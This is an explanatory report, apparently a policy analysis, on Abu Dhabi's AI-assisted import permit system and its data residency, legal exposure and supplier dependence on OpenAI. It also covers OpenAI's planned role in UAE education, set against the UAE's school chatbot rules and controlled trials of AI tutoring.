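Officials can also point to high public trust. Rashid reports that in the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 86% of people in the UAE trusted the government to "do the right thing", compared with 53% across 28 other countries. Ruba Al Hassan of DGE attributes this to the government's record of keeping its promises. But the question wasn't about AI or permits, and some respondents may have been cautious because UAE law punishes certain criticism of the state. High trust could also delay corrections if people who are wrongly refused assume that the government must be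 right.

Critics worry about consent, and Rashid's main example is Malaffi, Abu Dhabi's health record exchange, which had 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025. Providers can share records through it without a patient's written consent. Patients can ask for limits on sharing, but Rashid found it unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis while still letting doctors use their records. These concerns don't directly apply to MRG, which starts with an application that somebody chose to submit, but they could if TAMM starts sending MRG information that other departments collected for different purposes.

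The other dispute is whether democracies could copy Abu Dhabi's approach. Stanciuc argues that they couldn't, because it depends on an absolute monarch's power to reorganise the government. Rashid partly agrees, crediting money, years of integration and the authority to make departments take part. Al Hassan said "there is no more fighting," describing meetings of eight government groups that agree on a goal before they start talking.

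That authority could help after a mistake, since DGE could order every department to correct a faulty rule on the same day. But DGE could also spread a faulty rule just as fast, and departments that have stopped fighting may be slower to object.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh are much harsher about a separate federal plan to run half of the UAE's government services on AI agents within two years, which they call reckless, partly because the agents are supposed to act without human intervention. They also warn about people having no human contact to appeal to. MRG, as announced, avoids the first objection because officials make the final decisions. The second would apply if ADAFSA's officers stopped questioning the assessments, or if grievances went through the same system that recommended the refusal.

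## Where does the computing run, and who controls the data and the model?

MRG's model runs on GPUs in data centres inside the UAE, according to the official statement in Gulf News, but officials haven't named the site. Abu Dhabi keeps ownership of the data. OpenAI controls the model, and the US government could probably order OpenAI to switch it off.

### The path of one application

DGE has not published a diagram of the system, but the announcements and OpenAI's documentation suggest roughly this path for the hypothetical lamb shipment:

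1. The importer uploads the veterinary certificate, and ADAFSA's system saves it.
2. MRG's software sends the certificate, perhaps with the rules for chilled meat, to OpenAI's service.
3. OpenAI's computers confirm that the request comes from a valid customer and pass it to a GPU in the UAE.
4. The model reads the certificate and returns an answer, such as the date of issue.
5. MRG's software saves the finished assessment, and an officer decides.

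The first and last steps presumably happen on the government's own systems. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (DGE, 2025) opened a data centre for critical government data in Khalifa City in October 2025, with a backup site in Al Ain. ADAFSA's files could be stored there or on the Microsoft-based cloud that DGE bought through Core42.

### What does inference residency promise?

Inference residency is OpenAI's commitment to run a model on GPUs inside a chosen region. OpenAI offers it in the United States, Europe and the UAE. Data residency is a separate commitment about where OpenAI stores content. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, public bodies can use the UAE service through ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. MRG almost certainly uses the API.

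| What happens | OpenAI's published terms for the UAE |
|---|---|
| A GPU runs the model on the application | Inside the UAE |
| OpenAI saves content that a feature needs to keep | Inside the UAE |
| OpenAI extracts text from files, routes requests and checks logins | Possibly abroad (stated for ChatGPT) |
| OpenAI stores account details and usage statistics | Possibly abroad |
| OpenAI trains models on API data | Only if the customer opts in |

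The third row matters most for food imports. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* says that extracting text from a PDF may happen outside the region, because this work doesn't need a GPU. If the API works the same way, a computer abroad could open the lamb's certificate before a GPU in the UAE receives the text. MRG's engineers could avoid this by extracting the text on government computers first.

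OpenAI describes an arrangement for decrypting API requests within the region for the United States and Europe, but it doesn't mention one for the UAE. It also treats the template for a model's answer as system data, which it may store abroad. A template with fields such as "certificate date" and "transport type" would contain nothing about a particular importer, but it could reveal what ADAFSA checks.

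By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers in the UAE region must use one of two stricter settings, both of which normally keep their content out of those logs. They also need special approval and a signed amendment on data retention, and to send images they need an enhanced version of the settings. If MRG uses the standard service, someone must have signed such an amendment for it, and scanned certificates would probably need the enhanced version.

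OpenAI says in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* that it doesn't store in-region API requests and responses at rest on its servers, with some exceptions. Encrypted working data can stay on a GPU machine for up to 24 hours, and OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child abuse material. It can also withdraw the stricter settings for particular models, after written notice, to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. A meat certificate is unlikely to trigger these exceptions, but it is unclear what a support engineer fixing an ordinary fault could see, or from which country.

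The UAE service is also fairly new. Middle East AI News reported its launch by August 2026, but OpenAI and Abu Dhabi had been working together since early that year. The pilot may have gone live only after the launch. If it went live earlier, it either had early access to the service or ran its first version outside the UAE.

### Who owns the data, and has anyone checked?

CairoScene reports that the Abu Dhabi Government keeps ownership of data generated through the system, that the data are not used to train AI models, and that the computing follows local cybersecurity requirements. No published contract or independent audit appears to confirm these terms.

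The training term is believable because OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023, so Abu Dhabi didn't need to negotiate a special concession. The term would matter more if it also barred Inception42, which works on the pilot, from training its own models on importers' files. CairoScene's wording is broad enough to include that, but we would need to see the contract to confirm it.

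"Data generated through the system" is vaguer. It clearly covers the assessments, but may not cover the machine-readable rules, the instructions given to the model or the test cases. Abu Dhabi would need all three to change supplier. Ownership also doesn't determine who can see a file, since a company can hold a readable copy of one it doesn't own.

An auditor could test the claims fairly easily by sending marked test applications through MRG and tracing which computers handled them. The auditor would also need to inspect OpenAI's retention settings and the access rights of OpenAI's and Inception42's engineers. DGE could publish the findings without revealing security details.

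### Does MRG run at Stargate UAE?

MRG probably doesn't run at Stargate UAE, the large data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. None of the announcements places it there, and the pilot was in production before there was any sign that the site had opened.

Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus and would use 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of an agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the first 200 megawatts. By late October, G42 was still promising them for 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

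*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, was updated on 18 November. It estimates the running capacity at zero and projects 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for early 2028. Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site was a year old, so some of the GPUs could already have been running.

The pilot doesn't need anything that large. If MRG checks 200 applications a day and the model processes 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each, the total is 4 million tokens a day, or about 46 a second. One modern GPU server can process thousands a second, so almost any suitable data centre in the country could host the pilot.

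Keeping everything in one country leaves it more exposed to attacks there, though. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The government is now considering spreading the rest of the campus across several sites and building some of it underground, although G42 says work is going as planned.

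If an attack or a power cut stopped the UAE's GPUs, OpenAI could normally send requests to Europe, but doing so for MRG would break the promise to compute locally. DGE has not announced whether it would prefer a service that runs abroad or no service in an emergency.

### Does the UAE's data protection law apply?

The UAE's data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, probably doesn't protect the data in MRG, because it excludes "government data" and government authorities that control or process personal data.

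The law arguably still applies to OpenAI, because a private supplier isn't a government authority and the law places duties on companies that process personal data for others. ADAFSA would then be exempt, but its supplier would not. However, the exclusion for government data may apply no matter who handles the data. That reading seems stronger for files that OpenAI receives only because ADAFSA sent them, and it would leave protection mainly to the contract and Abu Dhabi's own rules.

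A new federal body may not fill the gap either. Aldane's *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* reported in June 2026 that the country would bring public data, AI and digital government under one authority. But the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority* describes the authority's job as ensuring compliance across federal entities, while DGE and ADAFSA belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

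This matters less for food imports than for the services planned next. An import file contains mostly commercial information, such as suppliers and quantities, along with a few names and signatures. An application for a freelance licence could include a passport, a home address and a work history.

### Could US authorities demand the data?

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires certain providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are stored abroad. OpenAI is a US company and runs the service, so a US prosecutor could argue that it controls data processed in Abu Dhabi.

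There are good arguments on the other side:

- **There may be nothing to hand over.** If OpenAI deletes each request after answering it, a later order would find little more than account records.
- **Prosecutors normally need a warrant for content.** They have to convince a judge that it probably contains evidence of a crime.
- **Someone else may control the data.** If G42 ran the machines and Abu Dhabi held the only encryption keys, OpenAI might have no readable copy.
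- **The orders could conflict.** UAE law restricts the disclosure of government information, and OpenAI could ask a US court to take that into account.

The last argument is weaker for the UAE than for some countries. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific way to object when an order would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the UAE doesn't appear to, so OpenAI would have to rely on a judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

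Intelligence agencies have had separate powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has let them require American providers to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. A foreign government's files are more likely to interest an intelligence agency than a prosecutor, though food certificates would probably not be a priority.

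Deleting data is probably the best protection, although a court can order a company to keep it. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because it held no such data for them. Zero data retention is one of the two settings open to UAE customers, so DGE should be able to say which setting MRG uses.

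### What would happen if Washington cut off the model?

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had to disable both for all users (Kahn 2026, *Fable and Mythos are back*). The government lifted the controls on Mythos first and then on Fable, and both were available again by 1 July. Kahn argues that customers learned it might be unwise to rely on such models for anything essential without a fallback.

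Running the model in Abu Dhabi would not prevent a similar shutdown, because OpenAI would have to obey the order wherever its GPUs were. The people with physical access to the machines would have no right to keep running its software.

The damage from a shutdown depends heavily on how many experienced staff remain. Suppose again that ADAFSA receives 200 applications a day. At the speeds in the queueing example (30 minutes each by hand, five with MRG), it needs 15 officers without the system and three with it. If the model is unavailable for two weeks, three officers can decide only 42 applications a day, and the backlog grows by 158 a day to about 2,200. If ADAFSA had kept all 15 officers, it would return to its old speed.

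An order identical to June's might not affect MRG, because those controls covered very advanced new models and the UAE service runs older ones. In August OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2 there, including through the API. By late November its API list for the UAE also included GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but no GPT-6 model. An order against OpenAI's business in the UAE would be much worse for MRG but seems less likely, because it would undermine Washington's own deal with the country. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for US technology.

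OpenAI's ordinary business decisions are more likely to cause disruption. The company chooses which models to offer in the UAE and when to retire them, and each change means retesting MRG. It also charges 10% more for regional processing on models released since 5 March 2026, which would include GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.2.

G42 may gain some influence over the models. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports talks about a ChatGPT for the UAE, and MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI and G42 to develop UAE-specific version of ChatGPT* describes it as mainly for government use. Neither article connects this version to MRG. A model customised for one country could read Arabic forms better, but it might be harder to replace.

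### Could the rules move to another model?

The machine-readable rules could probably move, but the amount of work depends on which of the three possible designs MRG uses.

| Design | If OpenAI's model stops | Work needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | All checks stop | Give another model the rules and retest every type of case |
| Fixed code | Checks continue | None at first, but staff need another way to draft future changes |
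| Mixed | Automatic reading of documents stops | Retest how the new model extracts facts and handles vague terms |

With the mixed design, officers could type in the certificate and shipment dates themselves, and the code would still apply the 30-day limit. That would be slower than normal but faster than checking every rule by hand.

Connecting another model would be the easy part of switching. Telnyx offers Kimi K2.6 on GPUs in Dubai, according to its *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live*. The interface is compatible with OpenAI's, so engineers might need to change little more than an address and a model name. But Kimi is Chinese, which would be awkward given the UAE's promise to Washington, and Telnyx is an American company. Abu Dhabi's Falcon models would be safer politically. They are open-weight, so the government can run its own copy, which no foreign supplier could withdraw.

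A replacement model would still make different mistakes. DGE could prepare by keeping perhaps 1,000 past applications with agreed answers and running them through a second model every few months. Officers could also practise working for a day without OpenAI. DGE has not announced a backup model or such a drill.

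## What is planned for schools and universities, and what can be expected of it?

OpenAI and Inception42 have agreed to support AI adoption in education across the UAE for five years, but they have published almost nothing more specific. They have not named any school, university or product, or given a number of pupils, a budget or a start date. As of early December 2026, no school or university appears to have signed a contract under the agreement. Some private schools had adopted ChatGPT in September, before the agreement.

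### What the agreement covers

The most specific promise in the official statement published in Gulf News is to deliver "enterprise solutions for large UAE organisations". That might include a university or a chain of private schools, but probably not a single primary school. Stanciuc wrote "schools", but the official text uses the broader word "education", so the two companies could satisfy the text with universities or adult courses alone.

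OpenAI has been much more specific elsewhere. It announced that it would work with Armenia's education ministry and the company Firebird to reach 50,000 students, teachers and researchers. They will get ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for educational institutions, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The UAE agreement lacks such details, probably because no education ministry signed it.

OpenAI had made announcements about education in the UAE before November. In 2025 *Introducing Stargate UAE* listed education among the sectors where the country would use OpenAI's tools. In January OpenAI (2026) included the UAE in the first group of Education for Countries, a programme that offers governments ChatGPT Edu, teacher training and joint research on learning.

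Four months later, OpenAI (2026) reported on the programme's progress, with figures or examples from Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Slovakia but none from the UAE. The report had no results from Italy or Trinidad and Tobago either, so the UAE's project may have still been at an early stage. OpenAI may be using the November agreement to deliver the programme in the UAE, with Inception42 as the local contractor, but neither company has confirmed this.

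### Who would have to act?

Three kinds of institution could turn the agreement into something that pupils or students use.

| Institution | Role | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Ministry of Education | Sets the curriculum for state schools across the UAE | Buy accounts or approve a pilot |
| Abu Dhabi Department of Education and Knowledge (ADEK) | Regulates private schools in the emirate | Accept the product, while schools decide whether to buy it |
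| Universities | Set their own rules for students and staff | Sign their own contracts |

ADEK has shown interest in AI but has other priorities too. Its new strategy for private schools covers national identity, health, future skills and teaching quality, according to Rasheed's *Abu Dhabi unveils new private education strategy*. The future skills include AI and reading in Arabic and English. ADEK also has 39 updated policies for private schools, and began its compliance checks with staff eligibility, careers guidance and physical education.

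ADEK (2024) requires schools to follow the federal data protection law. Because that law exempts government bodies, a pupil at a private school may have stronger legal protection than one at a state school, even if both use the same chatbot.

Universities could probably move fastest, since most of their students are adults. The United Arab Emirates University (UAEU) policy *Generative AI Usage by the Students* (2025) already allows students to use generative AI for academic work and research, within guidelines. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has hosted a course for educators, "ChatGPT Essentials for Higher Education", with G42 and OpenAI, according to AcademicJobs' *The Surge of Generative AI in UAE Higher Education*. KFUPM, a university in neighbouring Saudi Arabia, went further and announced in February 2025 that it was introducing ChatGPT Edu for students,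 faculty and researchers (KFUPM, 2025).

### AI as a school subject

State schools have taught AI as a separate subject from kindergarten to Grade 12 since the 2025–26 school year. The ministry trained more than 1,000 teachers for it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE deploys 1,000 school teachers for AI curriculum*. Pupils aged 6 to 14 were to have a class every two weeks, or perhaps 18 classes a year.

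According to Al Bayan, the curriculum's seven strands are the basics of AI, data and algorithms, the use of AI tools, ethics and fairness, applications in society, project design, and policy and responsibility. Most of this is teaching about AI. A class can learn how a program distinguishes photos of cats from photos of dogs, for example, without using a chatbot. The agreement with OpenAI seems to be more about using AI to teach, which raises different questions about cheating, privacy and whether pupils learn more.

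The ministry developed the subject with partners that included Presight, a G42 company, according to emirates7. Presight's work with the ministry could help its sister company, Inception42, sell OpenAI's products to state schools.

Microsoft has a head start with teachers. About 25,000 educators at 710 schools completed an AI course from Microsoft and Alef Education, an Abu Dhabi company, between 11 May and 30 June 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE trains 25,000 teachers in AI in seven weeks*. The ministry, ADEK and the private school regulators in Dubai and Sharjah took part. The course reached an average of 35 educators per school, enough to include a large part of the staff at many of them. These numbers don't show whether the teachers' lessons changed.

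### What are pupils allowed to do with chatbots?

The ministry published a manual on AI in classrooms early in 2026. Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026) reported it on 14 February. The main rules, as described by Ata, in *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*, are:

- Pupils under 13 or below Year 7 may not use generative AI.
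- Nobody may use it in exams or official assessments.
- Pupils may not present its work as their own without disclosure or a teacher's approval.
- Nobody may enter personal data about pupils, teachers or parents.
- Classes may use only approved platforms, under a teacher's direct supervision.

The age limit would be awkward to apply in some classrooms. A 12-year-old in Year 7 meets the grade requirement but is too young to use ChatGPT, so a teacher might have to let some pupils use it and give the rest other work.

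*Which AI tools can students use in UAE schools?* (Ata) lists ChatGPT as one of four approved platforms, along with Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. *4 منصات ذكاء اصطناعي للتعلّم والتدريس في مدارس خاصة* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported in September that private schools following the ministry's curriculum in several emirates had adopted the same four. OpenAI therefore has no monopoly in these classrooms.

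In late November the ministry and the AI minister's office published a guide for parents. According to Al Bayan, the guide presents AI as a tool for brainstorming, revision and practice, and tells pupils not to copy AI's answers. The ministry also warned that heavy use could weaken children's attention, memory and creativity.

The guide lists 12 tools instead of four. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) names them, including the music generator Suno, the research assistant Perplexity and the UAE's own Falcon. It is unclear whether the ministry has approved the other eight for pupils or is only giving examples. The difference matters to teachers because they must avoid unapproved platforms.

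Some of the guide's examples are for young children, such as a story about recycling for Grade 3, where pupils are about eight. These examples fit the age limit only if a teacher or parent writes the prompt and the child reads the result. The rules are less clear for homework, because the manual requires direct supervision by a teacher, and no teacher is present when a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT about an essay at home.

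### What might adoption consist of?

OpenAI and Inception42 have not named a product for UAE schools, so this can only be inferred from what OpenAI already offers:

| Product | Intended users | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu | Universities and, in some countries, schools | Provides managed accounts with stronger privacy controls |
| Study mode | Students | Guides them with questions and hints |
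| ChatGPT for Teachers | School staff in the United States | Provides a protected version for planning and other work |
| Certifications | Teachers and students | Teach and test practical AI skills |

ChatGPT for Teachers started in 2025 as a free service for nearly 150,000 teachers and staff. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) announced an expansion to 55 more school systems, with over 100,000 educators and staff. OpenAI has not announced ChatGPT for Teachers for the UAE.

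ChatGPT Edu seems the most likely product, because OpenAI has used it in several national programmes. OpenAI doesn't train models on ChatGPT Edu conversations, according to the launch terms in Electronic Specifier's *Announcing ChatGPT Edu*. OpenAI's ordinary terms have long required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18, which roughly matches the ministry's limit.

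Education customers in the UAE can also use inference residency, which keeps processing in the country, and store data there at no extra cost. At launch, inference residency lacked some features, including image generation, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Enables Inference Residency for UAE Enterprise and Education Users*. A school that insisted on local processing would have needed another tool for one of the ministry's suggested activities, making a labelled picture of the solar system.

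The ban on personal data could be a bigger obstacle. Managed accounts usually need a name or an email address. The ministry also counts audio recordings as personal data, so a pupil who practised spoken English with ChatGPT's voice feature might break the rule. A school could identify pupils by number instead of name and switch voice off, or the ministry could exempt a product whose contract it has checked.

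OpenAI typically starts with teachers, gives university students access to ChatGPT Edu and then runs small pilots in high schools. If it does the same in the UAE, the first visible result would probably be a university licence or accounts for a group of teachers. Pupils aged 14 to 17 might get a pilot later. Children under 13 would benefit only indirectly, for example if their teachers prepared better worksheets.

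### Estonia's national programme

Estonia is the most useful comparison because it combines a national rollout with a research plan. Its AI Leap programme, which the president initiated, aims to give every high school student and teacher equal access to AI tools for learning. By May 2026 it had given ChatGPT Edu to more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI.

The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying how AI affects learning among those 20,000 students over time. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings, but its May report did not include a measured effect on learning. The effect will be hard to measure if every school gets the tool at once, because there will be no group without it for comparison. The researchers could compare students with earlier year groups. They could also compare heavy and light users, but keen students may use ChatGPT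 more and would probably have done better anyway.

Other countries in OpenAI's programme have reported mostly usage figures and opinions. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, a modest start of about 34 each, or one or two per working day. In an early university survey in Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators reported higher productivity, with savings of around five hours a week. That would be a lot for a teacher, but the educators estimated the savings themselves, and some who gained nothing may not have answered.

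In Jordan, over a million students have "engaged" an AI assistant called Siraj. This is the largest figure but perhaps the least informative, because "engaged" could mean anything from asking one question to using it every day. If the UAE reports only the number of accounts, parents will not be able to tell whether their children are learning more.

### Pupils in Turkey did worse once the chatbot was gone

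Controlled experiments give better evidence, but their results are mixed. The best-known warning is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. The pupils practised maths in class and then took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group used a version of it set up as a tutor.

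Suppose a pupil asks for the solution to 4*x* − 7 = 21. The plain chatbot explains the steps and gives the answer, *x* = 7. The tutor version instead gives a hint, such as to get rid of the −7 first. Teachers had supplied the hints and correct solutions in advance, and the tutor was instructed not to give the full answer.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils who had no AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. But on the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had not.

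The likely reason is that many pupils copied the plain chatbot's answers instead of doing the work that would have taught them the method. They also didn't realise that the chatbot had hurt them, so a warning from a parent or ministry is less likely to work. Pupils who used the tutor did 127% better in practice but showed no clear gain on the exam, so good scores while the AI is available are poor evidence of learning.

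The plain chatbot often made mistakes in maths that current models would mostly avoid. Greater accuracy could help pupils who read the explanations carefully, but it could also make copying more tempting, since the copied answer would nearly always be right.

### Larger gains in Nigeria

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a much better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, to practise English with teachers in the room. The researchers chose at random which pupils could attend.

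Pupils with a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a written test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. The gain in English alone was 0.23, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. This is a large effect for six weeks.

The comparison group had no after-school programme, so the result reflects extra lessons and teachers' attention as well as the chatbot. Six weeks of extra English with a good textbook might also have helped. The English result is a fairer measure than the overall score, which includes AI and digital skills that students practised directly in the programme.

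The World Bank paper equates the gains to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. This comparison would not apply to the UAE, because it depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations is worth two years of schooling where pupils normally gain 0.15 a year, but only nine months where they gain 0.4.

A smaller British trial compared AI tutoring with human tutoring rather than with no tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, in which 165 secondary pupils got help with maths by text chat. In one group, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and an expert tutor checked each draft before sending it. The tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone.

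The difference is promising, but the trial was small and described as exploratory. An expert also read every message, which no school could afford for all its pupils. The trial shows that a supervised model can tutor about as well as a person, but it is weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT would teach a pupil using it alone.

### Which kinds of use help pupils learn?

| Trial | How pupils used AI | Adult's role | Result |
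|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Could ask for full answers | Teacher in class | 17% lower on the exam |
| Turkey, tutor version | Got hints | Teachers wrote the hints | About the same on the exam |
| Nigeria | Practised English after school | Teachers guided sessions | 0.23 standard deviations higher in English |
| Britain | Got step-by-step help by chat | Tutor checked every message | 5.5 percentage points higher on new problems |

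Whether the pupil still has to think matters more than the type of model. The two groups in Turkey used the same model, and their results differed because of the instructions and hints. A teacher's presence was not enough, since pupils with the plain chatbot also had a teacher in the room. The teacher has to notice copying, or the software has to make it difficult. Nigeria's programme also added learning time, whereas a chatbot that quickly finishes a pupil's homework reduces it.

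The ministry advises pupils to practise and revise with AI, check the results and do the thinking themselves, which mostly agrees with this evidence. But the advice works only if pupils choose the slower option, even when they are tired. OpenAI's study mode, which gives hints, could help, although when it launched in 2025 students could switch it off at any time. A contract for UAE schools would be more useful if it let teachers lock the hints on for homework and switch them off for other tasks, such as checking the grammar of a finished essay.

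Schools could also check for copying by giving a short test on paper a week after AI-assisted homework. If homework marks rise while test marks fall, pupils are probably handing in answers they don't understand.

A gradual rollout would give the UAE better evidence than Estonia may get. The ministry or ADEK could choose at random which schools start in the first year and which in the second, then test pupils in both groups without AI at the end of the first year. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need roughly 145 classes of 25, one from each school, or about 3,600 pupils, assuming that 15% of the variation in scores is between classes. More than 220 principals attended ADEK's last forum for private schools, according to Rasheed, so Abu Dhabi probably has enough schools for such a trial on its own.
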